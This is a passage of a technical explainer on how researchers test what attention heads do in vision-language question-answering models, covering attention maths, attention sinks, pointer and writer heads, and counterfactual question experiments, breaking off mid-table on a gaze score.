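# Testing what attention heads do in visual question answering models by changing the image, the question or the model

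## How a vision-language transformer answers a question about a picture

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. A person supplies a photo and asks what colour the car is, or whether there is a dog in the picture, and the system returns a word or short phrase. One use is to help people who cannot see the photo well. Researchers also use the task to test whether a system can combine vision and language. Most current systems are vision-language transformers, neural networks that take pieces of the image and the words of the question as input.

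Attention heads in a transformer compute weights that determine how much each piece of the input draws on every other piece. Overlaying these weights on the picture seems to show which parts the model used to reach its answer. Researchers test whether this is true by changing the question, the picture or a head and running the model again. Understanding these tests requires knowing what a head computes and where its result goes.

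*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool for inspecting attention heads. In an example from the paper, the photo has a knife near the bottom, and the question is "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The right answer is "no".

### From photo and question to tokens

Transformers work on tokens, small units of input that are each represented by a vector (a list of numbers). A program splits the question into words and word fragments and looks up a learned vector for each. The model that Jaunet and colleagues studied also has a special classification token, which doesn't represent a word, before the first word, and the model's answer comes from that token's final vector. A separate vision network turns the photo into more vectors, one for each detected object or one for each small patch, depending on the model.

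At this stage, the vector for "knife" is the same whatever the photo shows. Attention adds information about the photo to the vector as it passes through the model's layers.

### What an attention head computes

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer for translating text:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

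Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head uses the query and key only for matching, and the value is the content it can pass on. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are these vectors stacked for all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

For example, a head might compare the token "knife" with three objects in a photo: a knife, an apple and a plate. It multiplies the query of "knife" by the key of each object, number by number, and adds up the products. A larger sum means a better match. The head then divides each sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$, because sums over long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores would make training slow or unstable. If the results are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function raises $e$ to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

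The attention map is the table of all these weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. Each row adds up to one, so a head has to assign its weight somewhere even when nothing in the input is relevant to what it does. A bright cell in the map may result only from this requirement.

To finish, the head adds up the values of the three objects in those proportions: 0.67 of the knife's value, 0.24 of the apple's, 0.09 of the plate's. One more learned matrix converts the sum to the full vector length. The result is the head output for the token "knife". In the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with $A_{ij}$ for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map, $v_j$ for the value of token $j$ and $W_O$ for the last matrix,

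$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

An attention map shows only the weights $A_{ij}$. It leaves out the rest of the expression, which determines what the head outputs.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, because a single head would have to average everything together. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer.

### The residual stream and the scores

Head outputs do not replace a token's vector. The model adds them to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream: at any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write one layer's update for token $i$ as

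$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell},$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ now stands for the whole running vector after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of the outputs of all heads in that layer and $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, a block that processes each token separately.

Two things follow from this equation, and most of the experiments on heads rest on them. Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another, so if the vector for "knife" ends up holding anything about the photo, some head put it there. And because each head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can delete that term, or swap in another, and leave the rest of the layer as it was. (Later layers then receive a different input and may respond to it, which is where the trouble starts.)

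After the last layer, the model turns one token's vector into raw scores called logits. The model from *VisQA* uses the classification token, and a small two-layer network scores each of the answers that were common in the training data. Today's models use the last token of the input and score every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs the most probable answer or token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a model that gives "yes" 95% and "no" 5% has a logit for "yes" about 2.9 higher than its logit for "no", whatever their values.

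### Models that read object boxes

The early experiments on heads used models with two streams, the best known of which is LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019). An object detector first finds 36 objects in the photo. For each object, the transformer receives 2,048 numbers that describe its appearance, plus the coordinates of the box around it. Nine layers then process the words alone, five layers process the objects alone, and five cross-modality layers combine the two. In each cross-modality layer, the words first attend to the objects and the objects to the words, and then words attend to words and objects to objects.

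Jaunet and colleagues worked mainly with a small version that has the same layers but uses vectors of only 128 numbers and four heads in each attention step. It has 136 attention maps, few enough to show on one screen. The 14 single-stream layers have four heads each, giving 56 maps, and the five cross-modality layers each have four attention steps of four heads, giving the other 80.

These maps are also easy to read because each cell pairs a word with a box that has a label, such as "woman" or "shorts". However, the transformer never receives anything the detector missed, which caused the error in the knife example. The detector returned no suitable box for the knife, so no head could have attended to it, yet the small model answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence. Someone who looked only at the attention maps might blame the heads for the detector's error.

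### Language models that read image patches

Newer systems add an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. The language model receives these vectors as tokens, followed in the same sequence by the question. LLaVA-1.5, a family of open models that many of the experiments use, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), its encoder is the "ViT-L/14" version of the image network CLIP. The 14 is the width of a patch in pixels, so each image becomes 24 by 24 patches, or 576 tokens.

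The first of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, but since Qwen2-VL the number of image tokens has varied with image size, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) sets out in a comparison of the versions. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into one token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the running vectors in the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at several layers.

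The number of tokens makes a real difference to what the model can do. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, cut the image from 1,280 tokens to 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy on questions with two options fell from 88% to 76%. (With chance at 50%, 76% from 16 tokens is still surprisingly good.)

Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, 1,152 in all, as Gandikota and Bau (2026) note in *Gaze Heads*. With 576 image tokens and a question of 20 tokens, a single head's map would have about 355,000 cells, and each image token's column would stand for an unlabeled square of pixels. Nobody can go through a thousand of these maps by eye. Researchers have to compute a score for each head and look at the highest-scoring ones, so the choice of score becomes part of the experiment.

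These language models also apply a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the image comes first, the question cannot affect the image tokens, so their vectors are identical whether the question concerns the knife or the apple. The question can change attention only in the rows for its tokens and those after them. In LXMERT, the image and question tokens can affect each other.

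The mask lets image information reach the last token, where the answer comes out, either directly or through the question tokens. To see which route LLaVA-1.5-13b uses, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens on six types of question that the model normally gets right. Blocking the last token's attention to the image hardly changed the probability of the right answer for most question types. That probability fell by around 60% on average when they instead stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in the lowest layers. So in this model, image information goes mostly into the question tokens first, then moves to the last token in the middle layers. A map of the last token's attention to the image, which is the natural one to plot, leaves out most of that route. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other LLaVA models, but these are close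 relatives, and the result may not hold for models like Qwen3-VL.

### Right answers without the picture

Suppose someone shows a model a photo of a yellow banana and asks what colour it is, and the model answers "yellow". Jaunet and colleagues use this example to explain the problem with judging a model by its answers. The model may have learned that "yellow" is nearly always right for bananas, in which case it would say the same about a green one. This tendency to give a question's usual answer whatever the image shows is called the language prior.

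The prior was a serious problem in the first large VQA dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". A new dataset only partly reduced the problem by pairing similar images that have different answers to the same question, which makes the answer harder to guess from the question alone. Tan and Bansal report that a model with no access to the images still scored 44.3% on the new dataset, against 72.5% for LXMERT. On GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions that Jaunet and colleagues used for their tool, the figures were 41.1% and 60.3%, so a model without the images could reach roughly two thirds of LXMERT's score.

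How much current models depend on the prior varies greatly with the questions. When Kang and colleagues withheld the image from 20 models on two-option questions, accuracy fell from 57–94% to 49–60%, close to guessing. The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) clearly used the image, answering 40–69% of a set of basic questions correctly with it and 5–9% without it.

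*Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted image tokens at random and asked models yes/no questions about whether an object was present. With three quarters of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B was only about 3% lower, so a model can score well on such a benchmark with very little of the image. This is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems, because the remaining patches are spread over the whole photo and will often include some of the object.

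These are all averages over many questions, so they cannot show what happened on any one of them. A single answer can also mislead, as the knife example shows. "No" is the right answer to 67% of questions of its kind in the dataset, so a model that ignored the photo and gave the usual answer would have got this one right. The small model got it wrong, so it did not give the usual answer. A model might also use the wrong part of the photo, for example by basing its answer on a chopping board at the bottom without detecting the knife.

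Jaunet and colleagues count a model as relying on the prior when it wrongly gives one of the most frequent answers (the top 20% for that kind of question) and the right answer is among the rarest 20%. This test catches only mistakes, so it misses cases where the prior happens to produce the right answer, as with the yellow banana.

Finding out more requires changing the inputs or the model. Jaunet and colleagues built VisQA around two questions that came out of discussions with VQA specialists on their team. The first is whether a model's attention would be similar if the question concerned another object in the same image, so users can type in any question. The second is whether a given head, or group of heads, matters for the final decision. To test this, users can make the chosen heads spread their attention weight evenly over all tokens and run the model again.

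## What it means for attention to drive an answer

The two questions behind VisQA are easy to confuse because "the model attends to the knife" sounds like an answer to both. That sentence can imply at least four claims about a head. Researchers test each claim with a counterfactual query, a second run in which they deliberately change one thing.

1. The head's attention follows the question. To test this, a researcher keeps the photo, asks about the apple instead of the knife, and compares the two attention maps. If the same region is bright both times, the head was not responding to the word "knife".
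2. The head's output carries the relevant information. Here the researcher keeps the question, swaps in a photo where the knife lies somewhere else, and compares the two head outputs. If they are identical, the output holds nothing about the knife's position. If they differ, a common next step is to train a small classifier to recover the position from the output.
3. The answer needs the head. The researcher keeps both the photo and the question, disables the head and runs the model again. If the answer suffers, the head was necessary for it.
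4. The head's activity is enough to produce the answer. The researcher records the head's output on a photo with the knife at the top and inserts it into a run on a photo with the knife at the bottom. If the answer to "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" changes from "no" to "yes", that output was sufficient to change it.

The claim about following the question concerns only the weights $A_{ij}$ in the formula for the head output, while the claim about information concerns the whole output, $h_i$. Necessity and sufficiency depend on what the rest of the model does with $h_i$.

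Some of these claims can be true of a head while others are false. The head might put nearly all its attention weight on the knife but have a value matrix that discards position. Its output might contain the position, but later layers might not use it. Later layers might use it, but if three other heads supply the same information, disabling one head doesn't change the answer. The answer can also depend on a head that never attends to the knife, such as one that passes on the word "top".

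### Changed answers, probabilities and logit differences

Whether a head counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on how the researcher measures a change in the answer. Suppose a model answers "red" when asked the colour of a car, with "blue" as the runner-up. The logit difference, the score for "red" minus the score for "blue", is 2.0. Disabling one head lowers it to 0.5, a 75% drop, but the model still answers "red".

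Someone who counts changed answers would record no effect here. Someone who looks at probabilities would see "red" fall from 88% to 62%, if these were the only two possible answers. The size of the fall depends heavily on where the model started, as the same loss of 1.5 shows in three invented cases:

| Logit difference, before and after | Probability of "red", before and after | Answer |
|---|---|---|
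| 6.0 → 4.5 | 99.8% → 98.9% | stays "red" |
| 2.0 → 0.5 | 88% → 62% | stays "red" |
| 1.0 → −0.5 | 73% → 38% | changes to "blue" |

Most studies report accuracy, which depends on changed answers over many questions. Accuracy is what matters to someone using the model, but it misses effects too small to change an answer, and it makes a head look important when the model was nearly undecided anyway. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used changed answers for text classifiers with five or ten classes, but warned that they are probably too coarse a signal for tasks like translation, where almost anything might change the output.

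Logit differences are better for detecting what a single head contributes, but they compare only two answers. If disabling the head made "green" the top answer, the difference between "red" and "blue" might not change. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, avoid this by using what they call the truth margin, which compares the right answer with whichever other answer scores highest.

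Although disabling this head removes 75% of the margin, the effects of disabling the other heads need not add up to the remaining 25%. Disabling a different head might also remove 75%, if a later layer depends on both, and disabling yet another might increase the margin.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about whether attention explains a model's output concerned text classifiers from before transformers became dominant. In these models, a recurrent network (usually an LSTM) reads a document and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then passes a weighted sum of these vectors straight to the output layer. If attention weights can explain a model's output, they should do so in these models, because so little computation follows the attention layer.

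Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely do not explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in their reply *Attention is not not Explanation*, describe this argument as resting on two premises, consistency and exclusivity.

Consistency means that if attention weights show which words mattered, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input, and with the effect of leaving each word out. These two measures agreed well with each other, but neither agreed strongly with the attention weights.

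Exclusivity means that if the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should not give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights in trained models. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and found them easily on many datasets.

Serrano and Smith, working independently at about the same time, gave attention a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, which may differ from ranking the original words. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the output layer again. Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in 84–90% of documents, depending on the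 dataset, neither erasure changed the decision of their main type of model.

They also erased attention weights from largest to smallest until the model's decision changed, and compared this with erasing them in an order based on gradients. A good ranking should need few erasures. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the documents. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients. This is probably because once a vector contains information from many words, the weight on it no longer shows which words mattered. The problem should be worse in vision-language transformers, since the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them.

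Wiegreffe and Pinter found the consistency experiments convincing but objected to the use of exclusivity. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace put in new weights by hand, separately for each document, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the premise, because attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier reduces each review to one number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give nearly the same result.

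In their own experiments, they first checked whether these tasks needed attention at all. They trained models whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for every word and compared F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on detecting diabetes from hospital records. They dropped the news tasks from the rest of the analysis, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

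They had objected to weights put in by hand, so they then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This also worked, although the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention was clearly different.

The new weights were less useful, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes every word on its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights from the model trained to differ. Results were similar on two other datasets, but on a fourth, about anaemia, the original and new weights did equally well. So the original weights usually captured something real about which words matter, even though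 a model could make the same predictions without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and nothing in either paper rules out using attention for that purpose. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and they thought their results should make researchers hesitate to use attention for this.

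This leaves the question mostly open for transformers with many heads. Serrano and Smith state that they did not test multi-head attention and that it could behave differently, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a later study that included self-attention, the kind that transformers use. In that study, attention weights agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement on tasks with two texts, but they were not faithful explanations on tasks with a single text. The two-text result is mildly encouraging for VQA, which also combines two inputs, but it may not hold when one of them is an image.

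Exclusivity would almost certainly fail in a transformer, where hundreds of heads add to the same running vectors and many combinations could give the same answer. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to find which heads a particular model used for a particular question. The objection to weights set by hand is more serious, because it applies to much of the research on heads. Disabling a head, or steering it to another part of the image, can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A wrong answer may then be due to general damage and show little about what the head normally does.

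### Attention sinks

Some of the brightest spots in vision-language models' attention maps have nothing to do with the question, a problem the text classifiers did not have in this form. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives high weight to the same few image tokens whether the word is "knife" or "cup". They call these tokens visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker or a full stop attract a lot of attention but hold little information.

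The sink tokens mostly come from the background of the picture, and two of the numbers in each one's vector are far larger than the rest. The beginning-of-text token has its extreme values in the same two positions, and the language model that LLaVA was built from already had extreme values there before any training on images. Kang and colleagues could therefore identify the sinks from the vectors alone, without judging by eye which parts of a map looked irrelevant.

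Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. The model's performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. In the formula for the head output, each attention weight multiplies a value vector, and the sinks' value vectors are so small that they add little to the output despite their large weights. When Kang and colleagues measured the length of each token's weighted value, it was much smaller for sinks than for other image tokens.

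A bright spot on a sink therefore doesn't change with the question, and the blocking experiment shows that the answer doesn't depend on it. It helps to compare maps for two questions about the same picture, since any spot that stays bright in both may be a sink.

Kang and colleagues also tried redirecting the wasted attention. They selected heads that put a substantial share of their weight on the image, and most of that share on tokens other than sinks. In these heads, they moved 60% of the weight on sinks to the other image tokens. Accuracy on a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects rose from 84.8% to 85.9%, and the model also improved on the other benchmarks, mostly by small amounts. When they made the same change in every head, scores fell to zero because the model could no longer produce answers. Many heads evidently do things that don't involve the image, and putting weight on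 sinks may let them add almost nothing.

### Sharp attention and wrong answers

Even when attention falls on something relevant, it may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Mann and colleagues tested the common intuition that a model is more trustworthy when its attention is concentrated. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they averaged attention over heads and measured its spread and the number of separate bright regions it formed. Across 3,090 questions, the correlations with a correct answer were −0.012 and 0.001, both indistinguishable from zero.

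Averaging over heads might have hidden a few informative ones, so Mann and colleagues also looked at just the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, and combined several attention features for each model. The best $R^2$, the share of the variation in correctness that the features account for, was 0.008 for LLaVA, 0.080 for PaliGemma and 0.007 for Qwen2-VL.

Attention maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but it is hard to extract, and nobody could see it by looking at a heatmap. A neural network trained on LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. A classifier trained on the model's running vector at a single layer reached 0.956.

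The correlations are near zero partly because attention can be sharp when the answer is wrong and scattered when it is right. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions like "Is this a rainy day?", where the whole scene is relevant. They also describe a picture of three baseball players in which attention formed three separate regions, one sign that the model had distinguished the players, but LLaVA answered "Four" with 92% probability.

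Mann and colleagues still conclude that attention is causally necessary. When they masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no comparison with masking 30% of patches at random, which weakens this evidence. Random deletion did much less harm in *Seeing without Looking*, which suggests that the most attended patches matter more than others, though the two experiments may not have used comparable questions. Masking a patch also removes part of the picture for every head at once, so the result shows that the model needs what is in those patches but not which heads, if any, are necessary.

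A text-only experiment gives a similar negative result. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word. In the cases where it was most inclined to use the word, its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The study describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate whether the model uses the information.

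Measures of sharpness are limited because they don't account for where the attention goes. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" to the question "Is the dog wearing a collar?" while attending sharply to the dog, but it may not have attended to the collar.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured where models attend, using questions for which people had drawn a box around the evidence in the image. In the deeper layers, models gave patches inside the box more attention than patches outside it, even when the answer was wrong. In the layers that did this best, a patch inside the box had roughly an 80–85% chance of getting more attention than a patch outside it in the six models they measured.

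Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers by darkening the parts of the image that received little attention and asking the question again. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.67 percentage points on average, with no further training. They take this as a sign that the models had found the evidence but failed to use it, which they call "seeing but not believing".

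For four of the eight models, though, the attention came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of technical problems. One of these four had the largest gain, 11.1 points, so that gain cannot show that the model's own attention had found the evidence. The other four, which used their own attention, still improved by about 5.5 points on average, so the main result holds.

The term "seeing" is more doubtful. The questions mostly require reading text in documents, receipts and photos, and a model may attend to the right line of a receipt but misread the digits. Attention inside the box shows that the head drew on the right tokens, but not that its output contained the right number. Liu and colleagues averaged over heads and disabled none, so their experiments cannot show where the information was lost.

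### Pointer heads and writer heads

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied how a model finds the right picture among several. They measured each head's attention and output separately, then disabled heads to see which ones mattered. In their main task, the model receives five or six photos mixed with unrelated passages of text, then a question such as "Which caption best describes the image above that contains zebra?" All four captions mention a zebra, so the model has to find the photo with the zebra and check the captions against it.

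The experiments used the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each with 1,152 heads. All measurements came from the last token of the final mention of "zebra", where both signals were strongest.

To find "pointer" heads, Park and colleagues added up each head's attention from that token to each photo and checked whether the photo with the zebra got the most. The typical head attended most to the zebra photo about 20% of the time, close to the 18% expected by chance. The best head, which was head 10 in layer 21 in all four models, did so 87–92% of the time.

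This head also worked on Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions like "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" With ten photos to choose from, the head gave the most attention to the right one 79–84% of the time. CLIP, a standard system for matching text and images, chose the right photo 57% of the time. The full models answered 66–68% of the questions correctly, 11 to 16 points below their own head's success rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 10% for the photo and 50% for the answer, and a model that finds the sofa may still miss the bottle. But the results show that a model can answer wrongly even when it contains a head that attends to the right photo.

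"Writer" heads are those whose output can be used to identify the right photo. For each head, Park and colleagues trained a small network to match the head's output (the weighted sum of values, before the last matrix) to a photo, then tested whether it could pick the correct photo from 1,200 that were not in its training data. It picked correctly 47–60% of the time for the best heads and 8–10% for the typical head, compared with less than 0.1% by chance.

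To check whether the outputs contain more than the word "zebra" in some form, Park and colleagues retrained the networks to find the region around the object, choosing only among regions with the same kind of object. With the top 100 heads, the networks chose correctly in 42–48% of cases, against 6–9% by chance, so the outputs do carry information about the particular zebra.

The two rankings agreed only partly. Of the top 100 pointer heads, 35 to 47 were also among the top 100 writer heads, depending on the model. Two unrelated rankings would share about nine. Among heads that pointed to the right photo 30–40% of the time, the outputs of strong writers still gave correct matches about four times as often as those of weak writers. This is direct evidence that attention weights leave out much of what determines a head's output.

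To see which heads the models need, Park and colleagues divided the heads into three groups: those on both lists, those on only the pointer list and those on only the writer list. They set the outputs of 5 to 30 heads from one group to zero while the model processed the relevant part of the question. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of random heads. On Visual Haystacks, disabling heads on both lists caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Disabling heads on only the pointer list had a smaller and less regular effect, and heads on only the writer list were hardly more important than random ones.

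A fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gave the clearest results. It answered 76% of questions correctly with two photos, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how much more accuracy it lost, in percentage points, than with the same number of random heads disabled:

| Heads disabled | On both lists | Pointer list only | Writer list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
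| 20 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 1.7 |

Disabling heads that appeared on both lists reduced accuracy the most in all 30 combinations of head count and photo count that Park and colleagues tried on this model. InternVL3.5-8B was an exception to the general pattern. With five or more photos and at least 25 heads disabled, it lost at least as much accuracy from disabling heads that appeared only on the pointer list as from disabling heads that appeared on both.

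Some of the larger effect of disabling heads on both lists may come from stronger pointing, not from the combination of pointing and writing. Park and colleagues disabled these heads in order of how well they point, and the group contains the best pointer head in each of the four main models. The random heads came from all layers, while the pointer and writer heads are concentrated in the middle of the network, so the random comparison cannot separate the effect of these heads from the effect of disturbing the middle layers. However, most of the heads on only the pointer list are in the same middle layers, and disabling them usually did less damage, so general disturbance is less likely to be the main explanation.

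The results for writer-only heads also show why it is risky to infer that a model uses information just because a head's outputs contain it. A trained network could recover the right photo from these heads' outputs, yet the models answered about as well without them. Other heads may supply the same information, or later layers may not use it. Or these heads may contribute too little to change many answers. Park and colleagues measured accuracy, so a drop like the one from 2.0 to 0.5 in the red car example would not have appeared in their results. They also did not copy head outputs from one run to another, so their results don't show whether the heads on both lists would be enough to make a model answer from a different photo.

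## Asking about something else in the same picture

The simplest test of what a head responds to is to ask about the apple instead of the knife, which changes only the question. A researcher can compare the answers and the attention maps from the two runs.

Most of a head's weight should move from the knife to the apple if the head attends to the object named in the question, but not if the question has no effect on it. Some heads receive no information from the question. In the small model that Jaunet and colleagues studied, 20 of the 136 attention maps come from layers that process only the objects, so these maps are identical for every question about a given photo.

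If a language model receives the image before the question, an unchanged attention map supports a fairly strong conclusion. The image tokens have the same value vectors whatever the question is, so a head that gives them the same weights passes on exactly the same image information in both runs. That head can't explain why the model answered "no" about the knife and "yes" about the apple, though both answers may still depend on it. A changed map is harder to interpret because a new question changes several things at once.

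### Changing one word

Changing a single word keeps most of these things fixed. Jaunet and colleagues asked their model "Is the train blue?" and then "Is the train red?" about the same picture. VisQA subtracts one attention map from the other, cell by cell, so a difference near 0 means the attention in that cell hardly changed, and a difference near 1 or −1 means it changed completely.

They describe one head in the second cross-modality layer, where each object box attends to the words of the question. In this picture, the head linked a box to the colour word only if the colours matched. The box around a blue train put weight on the colour word when it was "blue" but not when it was "red".

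The word's position and the photo were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference. But the test covered only one head, one picture and one pair of words. A head that responded only to the word "blue" and to blue things would have produced the same result for this box, and ruling that out would take tests with more colours and objects.

The subtraction works because "blue" and "red" are in the same place in the sentence. Jaunet and colleagues warn that the two questions can differ by only a few words, or the rows and columns of the maps won't line up. For example, "Is this a mirror or a sofa" and "Is there a mirror in this image?" both have "mirror" as the fourth word, but the seventh is "sofa" in one and "image" in the other. Subtracting the maps would give a meaningless comparison between the model's attention to those two words.

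Each question also needs its own run. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains several questions about one scene, the earlier questions help guide attention to the targets of the later ones. If someone asks about the knife and then the apple in the same conversation, any difference in attention could therefore come from the order of the questions as well as from the object asked about.

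### Answers that contradict each other

For the mirror questions, Jaunet and colleagues compared the model's answers instead of maps. The model correctly answered "mirror" to "Is this a mirror or a sofa", a question from the GQA dataset, but answered "no" to "Is there a mirror in this image?" "Mirror" is the right answer to the first question in 85% of cases in GQA, so they suggest that the model may have used the language prior for that question.

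That is plausible, but the model may instead have weakly detected the mirror. To choose the mirror over the sofa, it needs only slightly more evidence for the mirror, but it may need much more to answer "yes" to the second question. It could therefore give both answers without relying on the prior. Asking "Is there a sofa in this image?" would help a little to distinguish these explanations, and asking the first question about a photo of a sofa would help more.

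Current models show the same kind of inconsistency. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V each got at least one of the two new versions wrong more than 15% of the time on GQA.

Attention also changed with the question format. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 19% of attention fell inside the box around the relevant object for open-ended questions, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. Fan and colleagues combined the attention maps from all layers into a single estimate of how much each image token contributed to the output. They then compared totals for regions of the image, because the questions had different numbers of tokens and they could not compare the maps cell by cell. This method can't show which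 heads changed.

The 15% may also overstate the effect of the format. Fan and colleagues started from correct answers. Some of these were probably lucky, and a lucky answer can become wrong however the question is asked the second time. Rewording the open-ended questions without changing their format would show how many correct answers become wrong anyway.

In the third VisQA case, the photo shows a pizza but no knife. Asked "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", the model wrongly answered "yes", the most frequent answer. It correctly answered "no" to "Are there knives in this image?", so it had the information it needed. It also answered "no" when the two nouns in the first question changed places, although this doesn't change the meaning. Jaunet and colleagues concluded that the model ignores the first noun in questions with "and". (With 19 heads that respond strongly to the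 word "both" disabled, it answered "no" in either order.)

They then tried the swap on all 34 questions with "and" in their evaluation set. Accuracy was 62% with the original order and 64% with the nouns swapped, a net difference of about one question. This small difference is not evidence against their conclusion, because a model that always ignored the first noun would get some questions right only after the swap and others right only before it, and the two groups could easily cancel out. It would be more useful to know how many individual answers changed, but Jaunet and colleagues do not report this.

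*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but made no detectable difference to accuracy, so average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers.

### The gaze score

Gandikota and Bau used a program to score every head by comparing its attention maps for different questions. They joined six panels from a comic side by side into one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, "What is happening in the *k*-th panel from the left?", once for each panel. For each question, they recorded each head's attention from the last prompt token to the image tokens and added up the weights within each panel.

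Only the panel's number changes between the six questions, and the last token has the same role in all of them, so alignment isn't a problem. (Reading from a different token could pick out different heads.) Each head gets a table with six rows, one for each question, and six columns, one for each panel. Gandikota and Bau averaged these tables over 500 strips. With $A_{k,j}$ for the attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, the gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

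$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Here are two invented heads and a strip of only three panels. The rest of each head's weight goes to text tokens.

| Question about | Tracking head: panel 1 | panel 2 | panel 3 | Indifferent head: panel 1 | panel 2 | panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Panel 2 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.40 | **0.15** | 0.05 |
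| Panel 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.05** |

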